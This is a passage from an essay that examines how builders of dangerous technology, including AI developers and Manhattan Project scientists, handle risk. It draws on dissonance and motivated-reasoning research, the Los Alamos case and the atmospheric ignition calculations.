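Several psychologists replied that the replication hadn't tested the theory properly. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) summarizes an objection by Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones. The students who received plain instructions rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Both groups would then have changed their minds for the same reason, and comparing them wouldn't show whether dissonance caused the change. The Harmon-Joneses also suspected that the essays were too long, that an unrelated task beforehand had made the essay seem less important, and that students blamed their discomfort on the pandemic.

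Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling, regardless of group. Students who argued for higher fees moved towards that position only if they reported feeling free. This looks like the effect Festinger's successors predicted.

Sleegers and colleagues answered that the link between feeling less free and keeping one's opinion could have another cause. A student who hates the idea of higher fees may feel cornered by the essay and also be unlikely to change her mind, without either causing the other. They also found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group had felt freer than their own low-choice group did, and the researchers had counted all of those results as support for dissonance. As for the unrelated task, they pointed out that people are nearly always doing something before they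 face a contradiction, such as washing dishes or feeding a baby. If a short task is enough to remove the effect, the effect can't matter much in ordinary life, presumably including a chief executive's working day.

Their strongest argument is that the earlier experiments were too small. They collected 104 earlier experiments of this type and found that half had fewer than 14 people per group. A study comparing two groups needs 86 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology. The largest of the earlier experiments had 70 people per group, and the average was about 17. Many of the published successes may therefore have been luck, and unsuccessful experiments may never have been published.

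None of this refutes the theory, as Sleegers and colleagues acknowledge, because they tested only one of several methods. In the textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues recommend more work on people who love animals but eat meat, where a replication planned in advance has had some success. They also recommend studying "induced hypocrisy", which is closer to the case of AI leaders. In these experiments, people publicly urge others to do something and then recall times they failed to do it themselves. In a 1994 study by Jeff Stone and colleagues, students who recorded a talk in favour of condoms and then listed their own lapses were more likely to buy condoms afterwards. An executive who publicly warns about AI while building it has done the first half of this procedure many times. He may avoid recalling his own lapses, or he may not see building AI as a lapse.

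### When Prophecy Fails

Much of the theory's fame rests on a story about a group that believed in flying saucers. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that spacemen would rescue her followers first. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group undercover. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that when neither the spacemen nor the flood arrived, the committed members believed more firmly. Martin said she had received a message that the group's goodness had saved the world. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity now called the newspapers and tried to win converts.

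Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared this account with the researchers' notes, recently made available in Festinger's archive. The group had been recruiting for months before the expected flood. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's chief followers, had published her prophecy in a magazine in September, and days before the flood was due, the researchers watched members working hard to convert five visiting boys. After the flood failed to come, the group broke up. Martin soon told the editor of a saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected spacemen to collect her physically, and she never defended the prediction in her later writings.

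The researchers had also interfered with the group. Martin regarded Riecken as a figure of spiritual importance and called him Brother Henry. On the night itself, Riecken dismissed her first attempt to explain the missing saucers and walked out of the house. Martin wrote the message about the world being saved only after he came back and declared that all his doubts were gone. Another observer invented messages from space for one of the members.

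Kelly goes a little too far in concluding that belief simply died. He counts only the prophecy and its replacement as the belief at stake, and by that standard the group did give up. But after dropping a claim that anyone could check against the weather, Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in spacemen and in messages from them, which nobody could check. Kelly found no record of either of the Laugheads formally recanting. Laughead had also told Riecken that night, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe", after explaining that he had given up almost everything. Riecken, a researcher, had begged him for reassurance, so the speech is poor evidence of how believers behave when left to themselves, but in it Laughead clearly stated a motive for believing.

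The study of the saucer group no longer counts as evidence and the effect of choice is in doubt, so nobody can assume that building something dangerous will create a strong inner pressure to think it safe. Repeatedly arguing for a position probably moves people towards it a little.

### How people reason towards what they want

The evidence for motivated reasoning is firmer. Kunda found in 1990 that people need a case for the conclusion they want, and that if they can't build one that would convince a neutral observer, they give up the conclusion or settle for a milder one. Their wishes bias what they remember, which rules they apply and how hard they look for flaws. Because each step feels like ordinary thinking, people believe they have been objective. They may not realize that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind.

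One of Kunda's experiments shows how selective the scrutiny can be. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little, but only when the article described the health risk as serious. Among men, whom the claim did not threaten, coffee drinking made no such difference.

Other experiments show that motivated reasoning has limits. Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong led students to think that either introverts or extraverts do better in life. The students then described themselves as having more of whichever trait was supposed to help. But extraverts who had learned that introversion was an advantage still called themselves extraverts, only less extreme ones, because they had too many memories of being outgoing to go further. The students in the 2024 replication fit the same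 pattern, becoming less opposed to higher fees but still opposing them.

If Kunda is right, bias should be greatest where a plausible case is easiest to make. An engineer can't talk herself into believing that a crashed server is running, but she could convince herself that a rival company would have been more reckless than hers, because there are honest arguments on both sides and nobody will ever test this.

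Wanting to be accurate helps, but the timing matters. Philip Tetlock asked people to judge a murder case and told some of them that they would have to justify their verdicts. Those who learned this before reading the evidence relied less on first impressions. Those who learned it afterward did no better than people who never had to justify their verdicts, presumably because they had already read the evidence carelessly and couldn't recover what they had missed by being careful later.

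### A lawsuit with a known answer

The most useful experiments for judging AI leaders had students negotiate a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony, maps and police reports from a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver, and they had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. They bargained over real money, at one dollar for each $10,000 in the case. Delay cost both sides money, and if they failed to agree, the driver paid the amount a judge had set after reading the same file.

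Before bargaining, each student privately guessed the judge's award and earned a bonus for coming within $5,000. The opponent never saw the guess, so exaggerating couldn't help in the bargaining and made the bonus less likely. The students still guessed in their own favour. When they knew their roles before reading the case, those playing the motorcyclist predicted awards about $18,500 higher, on average, than those playing the driver.

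Babcock and colleagues then had another set of pairs read the file before learning their roles, and changed nothing else. The gap fell to about $7,000, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 28 percent to 6 percent. Both sets of students had the same facts and the same interests when they made their guesses, so most of the bias must have come from how they had read the file. Someone who reads it as the motorcyclist notices the driver's mistakes more than someone who has not yet been given a side.

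In a real lawsuit, the plaintiff may be more confident because she knows more, or because only confident people sue. In this experiment, the researchers assigned the roles at random, which rules out both explanations.

Most people who run AI companies took their side before much of the evidence came in. A founder may have studied the risks for years and started her company with an open mind, but she read every later result about deception, misuse or failed safeguards as a founder. In this she resembles the students who learned their roles before they saw the evidence. The comparison is limited because the students had only a few dollars at stake and weren't experts with professional reputations. But expertise may not protect anyone from this bias, since experts can also think of more reasons to support their side.

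In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein described attempts to remove self-serving bias. Warning students about the bias led them to expect it in their opponents but didn't bring the two sides' predictions closer together. Asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better, shrinking the gap between predictions from about $22,000 to under $5,000 and cutting failed negotiations from 35 percent to 4 percent. An executive who says he is aware of his own conflict of interest therefore gives little reassurance. He would give more by writing a list of the best arguments against his company's existence and taking it seriously.

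### A biased decision behind an honest warning

Motivated reasoning can influence even someone who openly puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent, though a lower number would be more comforting. His decision to build depends on comparing that risk with what he expects to happen if he doesn't build, and he can exaggerate how bad that alternative would be.

Suppose a founder thinks the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent if her company builds advanced AI. If it abstains, she thinks there is an even chance that a less careful company takes its place. She puts the risk at 29 percent if that happens, and at 19 percent if the whole field slows down instead. Her overall estimate if her company abstains is the average, 24 percent. Because that is lower than 25 percent, she should stop building if her reason for doing it is to reduce the risk.

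Now suppose she would hate to stop. She recalls every reckless thing a competitor has done, and she reads each new announcement from China as proof that nobody will slow down. Her estimate of the chance that someone worse would step in rises from 50 to 80 percent, and she changes nothing else.

| | Before bias | After bias |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a less careful company takes her place | 50% | 80% |
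| Risk of catastrophe if one does | 29% | 29% |
| Risk if none does | 19% | 19% |
| **Risk if she abstains** | **24%** | **27%** |
| **Risk if she builds** | **25%** | **25%** |
| Conclusion | Stop | Build |

She still puts the risk at 25 percent on stage, and she means it. Her words, plans and feelings are all consistent with believing that the danger is real and that her company reduces it, so her beliefs aren't divided. A listener who checked only whether she was sincere about the risk would find nothing wrong.

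Kunda's limit on motivated reasoning helps to explain why the bias might affect a founder's view of what competitors would do in her absence. If she has publicly given a figure for the risk, she would have to explain a sudden drop, and colleagues who study the risk would object. Almost nobody keeps track of her view of competitors, and plenty of evidence supports it, since they really are racing. If her new estimate of what they would do is wrong, this is also self-deception as Alfred Mele describes it.

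The example shows only that such a bias is possible, since the 27 percent could be correct. The example also assumes that the founder cares only about the risk. If she expects AI to cure major diseases and thinks her company would deliver those cures sooner, she might knowingly accept an extra point of risk. But three percentage points were enough to reverse her decision, and nobody can estimate either of these quantities to within three points.

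### When a whole group looks away

A founder also works among people who share her hopes, and Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models mathematically how that can affect a group. In the model, members of a group work on a joint project. They care about how it turns out and how they feel about the future in the meantime, so hope matters to them even if it later proves false. When news arrives that the project is bad, each member can either accept it and stop working, or explain it away, forget it and carry on. The outcome then affects every member, whichever they chose.

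In an example with invented numbers, if everyone works, a good project is worth 10 to each member and a bad one is worth −10. One fifth of that result depends on a member's own work and four fifths on everybody else's. If nobody works, the result is 0. Working takes effort worth 1. News is good 80 percent of the time, and a member's feelings while waiting are worth a quarter of the result she expects.

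Suppose the news is bad. If a member called Ana denies it, she keeps working and loses 1 through wasted effort and 2 through the harm her own work does to her. Her total loss of 3 is the same whatever the others do, but the benefit of denial depends on them.

| | Everyone else faces the news | Everyone else denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Result Ana expects if she faces it | 0 | −8 |
| Result Ana expects if she denies it | +10 | +6 |
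| Value of feeling better (a quarter of the difference) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Cost of denial | 3 | 3 |
| What Ana does | Faces it | Denies it |

In a realistic group, the truth isn't too painful because everyone will stop and the project will end at 0, so denial would do Ana more harm than good. In a group of deniers, facing the truth means knowing that the others will carry on and that she will suffer for it, which is painful enough to make denial worthwhile. Denial gives her less hope there (6 rather than 10), because she knows that people like her forget bad news and so can't fully trust her memory when it contains none. But hoping for 6 is still much better than expecting −8. The same people with the same facts can therefore settle into shared realism or shared denial, and once they have, nobody gains by changing alone.

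In Bénabou's model, denial spreads when other people's denial makes the bad outcome worse for you. If a disappointing project would still do a little good, the deniers' work on it benefits you, so the truth becomes easier to face and denial limits itself. In a version of the model with a hierarchy, realism or denial spreads from leaders to the people below them, because a leader's mistakes do those people the most harm.

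AI development seems to meet the condition. If the technology is as dangerous as some of its builders say, each laboratory that ignores the danger makes the future worse for people at all the others. A researcher who expects competitors to keep racing has more to gain from believing that AI will turn out well.

People who announce a 25 percent chance of disaster aren't denying that the risk exists, so Bénabou's model would fit them better if the bad news they denied were something like "our company is making this worse". But a race could look the same from outside without any denial. If every founder correctly believes that the others won't stop, each may decide to continue knowing the risks. We therefore can't tell whether the model applies just from seeing that everybody keeps building. We would need to know what people at the laboratories believe and whether those beliefs change when a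 respected leader faces bad news in public.

### An explanation that could fit any answer

Motivated reasoning can seem too convenient as an explanation for people's estimates of AI risk. Critics can say that a developer who gives a low estimate wants to protect his profits, and that one who gives a high estimate wants his product to seem powerful. They can say that safety researchers who give high estimates need the danger to be real to justify their careers, and that sceptics who give low ones enjoy feeling sensible. An explanation that fits every estimate equally well doesn't support any of them. Critics could make the same kind of accusation against experts on nuclear war or climate change.

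Dissonance theory has the same weakness. In the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a commenter argued that if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues are themselves an example of dissonance, because they saw their prediction fail and then tried to win converts to it. But if a study's failure counts as evidence for the theory it was meant to support, it is hard to imagine what would count against that theory.

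The mock lawsuit doesn't have this problem, even though its participants made errors in both directions. Babcock and colleagues could predict that the motorcyclist's side would guess high and the driver's side low. If the two sides had made the same guesses, or if learning their roles late had made no difference, the explanation would have failed. An explanation that covers errors in both directions can still be tested if the motive is identified beforehand and determines the direction.

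Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI. They could write a file about a fictional laboratory, its competitors and its safety record, and randomly assign readers to be its founder or an outside regulator. Half would learn their role before reading and half afterwards. Everyone would estimate the risk of catastrophe if the laboratory builds its AI system and if it doesn't, and would earn a bonus for estimates close to a neutral panel's. If the founder in the earlier example is typical, founders and regulators should roughly agree about the risk of building, but founders should give a higher estimate of the risk of not building. That gap should be smaller among people who learned their role after reading. If founders and regulators gave the same estimate for not building, that would count against the explanation.

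Real companies are harder to study because they don't hire at random. Someone who already thinks that abstaining would raise the risk to 27 percent has a good reason to join a laboratory, while someone who thinks the risk would be 24 percent has a good reason to stay away. A survey would then find staff more convinced than outsiders that abstaining is dangerous, even if nobody had reasoned badly. Repeated estimates from the same person would be more informative, especially if she recorded the first before receiving a job offer. A rise soon after joining would suggest bias, unless she had learned something inside that justified it. How people spend their own money is another check on their beliefs, so the homes that mortgage traders bought before the 2008 crash are useful evidence.

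One can also compare a developer's forecasts across different questions. If motives are distorting them, they should be worse where no result will ever correct them. A developer who predicts next year's models accurately but gives consistently favorable assessments of her own company's effect on the world would fit this pattern. If she is overconfident about everything, she is probably just optimistic by temperament.

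### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

Some AI developers have begun to use *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, for a claim about how safe a system is. The format starts from the desired conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through an example about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The main claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two narrower claims support it: the system wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional attacks, and it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Evidence and further arguments support each of those.

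The company that writes the safety case usually wants to release the system, so its staff are much like a student who reads the file already knowing that she is the driver. They start with a conclusion and must find an argument for it that a neutral reader would accept. This isn't dishonest, and aircraft and car makers also have to argue that their products are safe. A written argument also gives critics something specific to challenge, which they don't get from a founder's private reasoning about her competitors.

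Barrett and colleagues warn of the "inevitable blindspots" of developers who assess their own systems, and recommend that people inside and outside the company be given the explicit task of searching for flaws. The lawsuit experiments support this recommendation, because looking for weak points in their own case helped the students and knowing about the bias didn't.

Small biases about individual components can add up to a large error in confidence about the whole case. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the cyberattack case with seven components, all of which have to hold. To be 95 percent confident in the fragment, a developer must be about 99.3 percent confident in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. The researchers doubt that anyone can justify such confidence about uncertain future events. A developer who was really 97 percent confident in each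 component should be only about 81 percent confident in the fragment, but rounding each component up by a little over two points would raise that to 95. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the aircraft software standards that specify how much checking is enough, so developers decide that for themselves.

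## Los Alamos: who stopped when the reason for the bomb disappeared

People who build something dangerous usually give a reason that holds for as long as they are building it, so nobody can tell whether they continue because of that reason. The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that made the first atomic bombs, is an exception. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945 without having come close to building one, and the Americans didn't test their own until 16 July.

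Those ten weeks allow a *removal test*, a check of whether people change their conduct once the reason they gave for it no longer holds. Suppose a man says he drives to work only because the railway line is closed. If the line reopens and he takes the train, he was probably telling the truth. If he keeps driving, he may have been wrong about his own motives, but he may also have found a new reason to drive or not know that the line has reopened. To tell which, we would need to know when he heard about the reopening and what he said about it then.

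### What the scientists knew about Germany

The scientists' fear of a German bomb was real at the time, not an excuse invented afterwards. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a secret memorandum from the project's Chicago laboratory, called German work on the weapon "the main motivation" for what American scientists had done. Robert Wilson, a physicist who ran a research division at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, described the same fear in the 1981 documentary *Day After Trinity*. He said a Nazi victory had seemed to threaten "a thousand years of dark ages".

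The end of the fear is harder to date. According to the film, American intelligence learned in late 1944 that the German effort had failed. But Franck and colleagues wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German achievements until the last day of the war in Europe. Preston (2017), a student thesis on Allied intelligence, likewise concludes that the Allies were unsure until shortly before the surrender, because their intelligence was fragmentary. Intelligence officers presumably didn't share everything they learned with chemists in Chicago. For most of the scientists, then, the fair starting date for the test is 8 May 1945, when Germany's surrender ended any possible race with Hitler.

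### Joseph Rotblat's departure

One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, heard sooner and left. He was a Pole who had come to Los Alamos with the British team led by James Chadwick. In March 1944 he was living in Chadwick's house when General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, came to dinner. Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, that Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though he didn't claim to remember the exact words. The remark shocked him because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany.

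Rotblat still stayed another nine months. In later remarks quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he had long doubted that the Germans could build a bomb, but kept working in case they found a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had given up, and he asked to go home.

The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but he could show that agents had made up many of the conversations in the file. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on the cover story that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He later moved into medical physics and campaigned against nuclear weapons.

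Rotblat passes the removal test about as clearly as anyone could, because he stopped when his reason disappeared. The evidence is weakened by the fact that he gave a false explanation in 1944 and the true one only decades later. He was probably also worried about his wife. But his later career fits his account, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

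Rotblat also asked why others who had feared a German bomb didn't leave. From conversations before and after his departure, he concluded that the most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists felt that the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some put off the debate until the end of the war with Japan, because they believed a bomb that ended it quickly would save American lives. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat counted all of these people as a minority with a social conscience. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

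This is one man's account of other people's motives, and because he left, he might judge those who stayed harshly. But a letter from 1945 supports what he wrote about curiosity. The physicist Leo Szilard had asked Edward Teller, who worked at Los Alamos and later helped found a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, to help oppose the bomb's use. In *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*, Teller (1945) wrote that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience" and that he had worked on the bomb "because the problems interested me". He wasn't hiding the danger from himself, since he called the things they were working on terrible. Germany's defeat didn't affect his interest in the problems.

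### Robert Wilson's meeting

Wilson had been a pacifist before the war. In *Day After Trinity* he said he would like to think that when Germany fell he would have thought it over and walked away, and that he couldn't understand why he hadn't. The idea "simply was not in the air". He compared himself and his colleagues to automatons. Frank Oppenheimer, a physicist and brother of laboratory director J. Robert Oppenheimer, remembered that after Germany's surrender "nobody slowed up one little bit".

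Wilson had raised the question himself by putting up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", the gadget being the bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he said that those attending argued intensely about why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was won, or nearly won. He remembered about twenty people meeting in a very cold building sometime between January and April 1945. In the film he had put the attendance at 30 to 50. Either way, some of the scientists did question the work, probably before Germany surrendered.

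Robert Oppenheimer had warned Wilson that the meeting would get him into trouble with army intelligence, but Oppenheimer came anyway and, as Wilson remembered it, dominated the discussion. Delegates were about to gather in San Francisco to found the United Nations. Oppenheimer argued that they would design the peace badly if they didn't know that atomic bombs were possible, and that the military might keep the secret after the war. The group agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it so that the world would know, which Wilson in 1982 called "the rationalization".

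The argument may have been sound, but it came with a deadline, so the removal test applies to it too. The conference opened on 25 April, and the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the first test, which therefore came too late to inform the people writing it. A defender could reply that the United Nations didn't formally exist until October, so a demonstration in July was still worthwhile. Wilson described later discussions about how to use the bomb, but none in which the group asked whether its new reason still held.

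The argument also required only a demonstration. Wilson suggested to Oppenheimer that they invite Japanese observers to the test. Oppenheimer asked what would happen if the test failed, and Wilson answered coldly that they could kill all the observers. He hadn't meant it and was appalled that he had said it.

Hiroshima affected Wilson far more than Germany's surrender had. His wife Jane recalled in the film's second part, *The Day after Trinity*, that he had thrown garbage cans around at a party for the victory in Europe. After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, he felt so ill that he thought he would vomit. When the war ended, he gave up his security clearance and never worked on nuclear energy again. Frank Oppenheimer heard the news of Hiroshima over a loudspeaker and was first relieved that the bomb hadn't been a dud. Before the announcer finished the sentence, Oppenheimer was horrified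 at the number of dead. He didn't think he had really pictured "all those flattened people" until then.

Frank Oppenheimer's case is the nearest thing to compartmentalization in these accounts. He knew what a bomb does to a city, but for months this knowledge seems to have had little effect on how he felt about his work. He had a partial excuse, because he and his colleagues had often talked about a demonstration with nobody in range, and he may honestly have been picturing that. People can also be unmoved by something they know only in general terms, even if they aren't avoiding the thought. The Athenians in Hume's story felt little temptation because they knew only in general terms that a secret plan would benefit them.

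### Secrecy is different from a divided mind

Under need-to-know secrecy, people receive only the information their job requires. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) writes that much of the project's secrecy was mainly meant to keep the Germans from learning about the bomb. That purpose disappeared in May 1945, but the secrecy continued. Officials also used it to discourage awkward conversations. Oppenheimer cited army intelligence when he tried to talk Wilson out of his meeting, and the ban on Rotblat discussing his reasons for leaving kept his example from spreading. In 1981, Wilson said he didn't know of anyone who had left, or suggested leaving, when Germany fell, but he acknowledged that there might have been someone he hadn't heard of. Rotblat had left the same laboratory a few months before the German surrender. If he had been free to explain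 why, others might have considered leaving too.

Secrecy of this kind divides facts among different people. A typist at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that produced uranium for the bomb, may not have known what the uranium was for. If so, she had no belief about the bomb to keep out of her decisions, and learning its purpose from a supervisor would have given her much to consider. Someone who compartmentalizes their own knowledge already has the fact but doesn't use it, so hearing it again may change nothing.

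Wilson visited Chicago about once a month as a courier and could tell each laboratory what people at the other were saying about a demonstration, but he never learned that Chicago had sent the government a formal proposal for one. Secrecy may explain why he didn't join forces with the Chicago scientists, but not why he kept building, because he knew what the bomb was and that Germany was beaten.

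Secrecy can still help a person avoid questioning his work. A physicist who couldn't discuss the project with his wife, his old teachers or a newspaper had fewer people around him who might ask why he was still working on it. Los Alamos also moved to a six-day week shortly after the news about Germany came in, and Wilson recalled working most nights until he nearly collapsed.

### Chicago's objections

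On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a government advisory group, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, briefed its staff the next day. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a flurry of activity there, and on 11 June a committee under the physicist James Franck produced its report.

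Franck and colleagues expected readers to find it strange that scientists who had started the project now hesitated to use the bomb. They answered that they had worked so fast because they feared Germany. They recommended showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If the United States surprised the world by destroying a city, they argued, nobody would trust it when it proposed to ban such weapons. If a ban was hopeless, they thought the country should delay the arms race by keeping its rivals guessing. They estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

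The committee didn't ask anyone to stop work. It wanted the United States to finish the next stage of production before any arms race began, which would give the country a substantial stockpile within five or six years.

*A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) came closer to applying the removal test. Seventy scientists at the Chicago laboratory signed it on 17 July, the day after the first test. They wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, and that "with the defeat of Germany, this danger is averted". They asked the president not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms of surrender in detail and Japan had refused them. They too said nothing about halting production, and they granted that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare".

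The end of the German threat changed these scientists' views on what the government should do with the bomb, but not on whether to keep building it. Those positions aren't necessarily inconsistent, because a person can think it right to have a weapon but wrong to use it first, and by July the bomb existed whether they resigned or not. It may also have been easier to object in Chicago, which had finished most of its work, than at Los Alamos, where everyone was rushing to meet a test date. Signing carried some risk. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, found lists, made after the petition, that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the dates their jobs ended. Dannen infers that officials used the lists to retaliate.

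Szilard tried to get support for his petition from the other sites. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he pointed out that Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although Germans had risked their lives by speaking out, whereas the scientists risked only their superiors' displeasure. Many people at Oak Ridge signed before the military stopped the petition there as a security risk, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. At Los Alamos, Teller decided not to circulate it. He told Szilard in 1945 that no amount of protest would "save our souls". Decades later he said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating it and that he was ashamed of having listened. He may have meant both statements, but the later one puts more of the responsibility on Oppenheimer.

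### The case for staying

Many scientists had always been working to defeat Japan as well as Germany. The atomic programme was small until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and Japan was still fighting in the summer of 1945. *Day After Trinity* puts American casualties on Okinawa alone at 50,000, and Americans expected an invasion of the Japanese mainland to be worse. Robert Krohn, a young physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that the troops waiting to land on Japan's beaches "were happy for the bomb, believe me". Someone who had joined to help win the war had no reason to stop when Germany surrendered in May. If a scientist had resigned, the project would have gone on without him, as it did after Rotblat left.

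When Oppenheimer said after the war that physicists had "known sin", many of his colleagues from Los Alamos were furious, according to the physicist Freeman Dyson. They said they had done an honest technical job to win the war and were no guiltier than anyone else who made weapons.

Frank Oppenheimer disagreed about what had kept them working. "The machinery had caught us in its trap", he said, and they were anxious to see the bomb work. He said the reason wasn't that they understood what it would mean against Japan. Both of Wilson's accounts also say that the argument that persuaded the meeting was about the United Nations. If saving soldiers' lives in the Pacific had been everyone's main reason, it would probably have settled the question.

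The evidence for each motive comes from different times:

| Reason for carrying on | Written in 1945 | Remembered decades later |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific curiosity | Teller said that the problems interested him | Rotblat called it the most frequent reason |
| Ending the war with Japan | Szilard's petition granted that the bomb might be effective | Rotblat heard it from colleagues |
| Informing the world | Franck and colleagues wanted an international demonstration | Wilson said it decided his meeting |
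| Momentum | | Wilson and Frank Oppenheimer |
| Fear for one's career | | Rotblat heard it from colleagues |

Only later recollections mention momentum as a reason the work continued. Wilson and Frank Oppenheimer may have exaggerated it after seeing what the bomb did, since having been caught up in the work is easier to live with than having decided to continue. But people caught up in their work don't usually write memos about it, so the lack of records from 1945 is only weak evidence against their account.

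Staying was therefore defensible, and some people probably stayed for the reasons their defenders give. But staying was a considered gamble only for those who weighed the choice. A few dozen people, in a laboratory town of about 6,000, did so once at Wilson's meeting. There is little sign that Germany's defeat led most of the others to reconsider.

### Whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere

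The physicists paid closer attention to a different reason for stopping. In 1942 Teller had calculated that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make atomic nuclei in it fuse. Fusion releases energy, which would heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion. If each region produced energy faster than it lost energy, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone.

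Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to discuss this with Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work. "I didn't believe it from the first minute", he said in 1982, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Before the test, Bethe estimated that the bomb would be far too cool to cause ignition. But according to Physics Today, nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule it out.

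The best-known calculation is in LA-602, a report that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin completed in August 1946. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen nuclei would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Where they were unsure, they assumed the worst, for example that the energy from each reaction stayed where it was produced and kept the air hot. They called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor, and a value above 1 meant the reaction would die out. On their assumptions, the safety factor fell as the air got hotter, but only to about 1.6, at around 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature.

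The report ended more cautiously, leaving open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way and saying that the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, takes this as evidence that the project went ahead with the first test despite remaining doubts. The report came out 13 months after the test, so it doesn't support that claim. But the doubts before the test may have been greater. In October 1945 Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been higher for the first bomb, because they had been extrapolating further from what they knew. Teller was then arguing for a much larger hydrogen bomb, and had reason to make it sound safe by comparison.

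According to a popular story, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been above about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly lower. The novelist Pearl Buck reported this in 1959 after interviewing him. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at that limit amounts to some 6,900 expected deaths, not counting later generations. Bethe remembered the calculations quite differently. In a 1991 interview quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, he said Konopinski had shown that igniting the atmosphere was "incredibly impossible".

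The kind of calculation in LA-602 also makes Buck's story doubtful, because it doesn't produce a probability. A safety factor of 1.6 means that the reaction dies out if the physics is right, but it doesn't measure how likely the physics is to be wrong. If Compton had a figure of three in a million, it was probably someone's guess about the chance of a mistake.

Some of the behaviour around the test looks careless. *Day After Trinity* describes young technicians horrified to overhear Fermi taking bets on whether the bomb would incinerate New Mexico. He was probably joking. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser to the project, wrote in his *Notes on the “Trinity” Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range* that when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he immediately thought the atmosphere had caught fire. He could have trusted the calculations and still been frightened.

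On balance, the physicists took the risk seriously. They raised it three years before the test, gave it to capable people and checked it against pessimistic assumptions. The assumptions in LA-602 were deliberately unfavorable, which is not what one would expect from people explaining the danger away. Bethe (1946) told the public that March that concern about such a chain reaction was "very well taken", although he later said he had never believed in it. But everyone who checked the answer before the test was also working on the bomb, and need-to-know secrecy kept it from outside physicists who might have found a mistake.

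## Livermore: how nuclear weapons designers lived with their work

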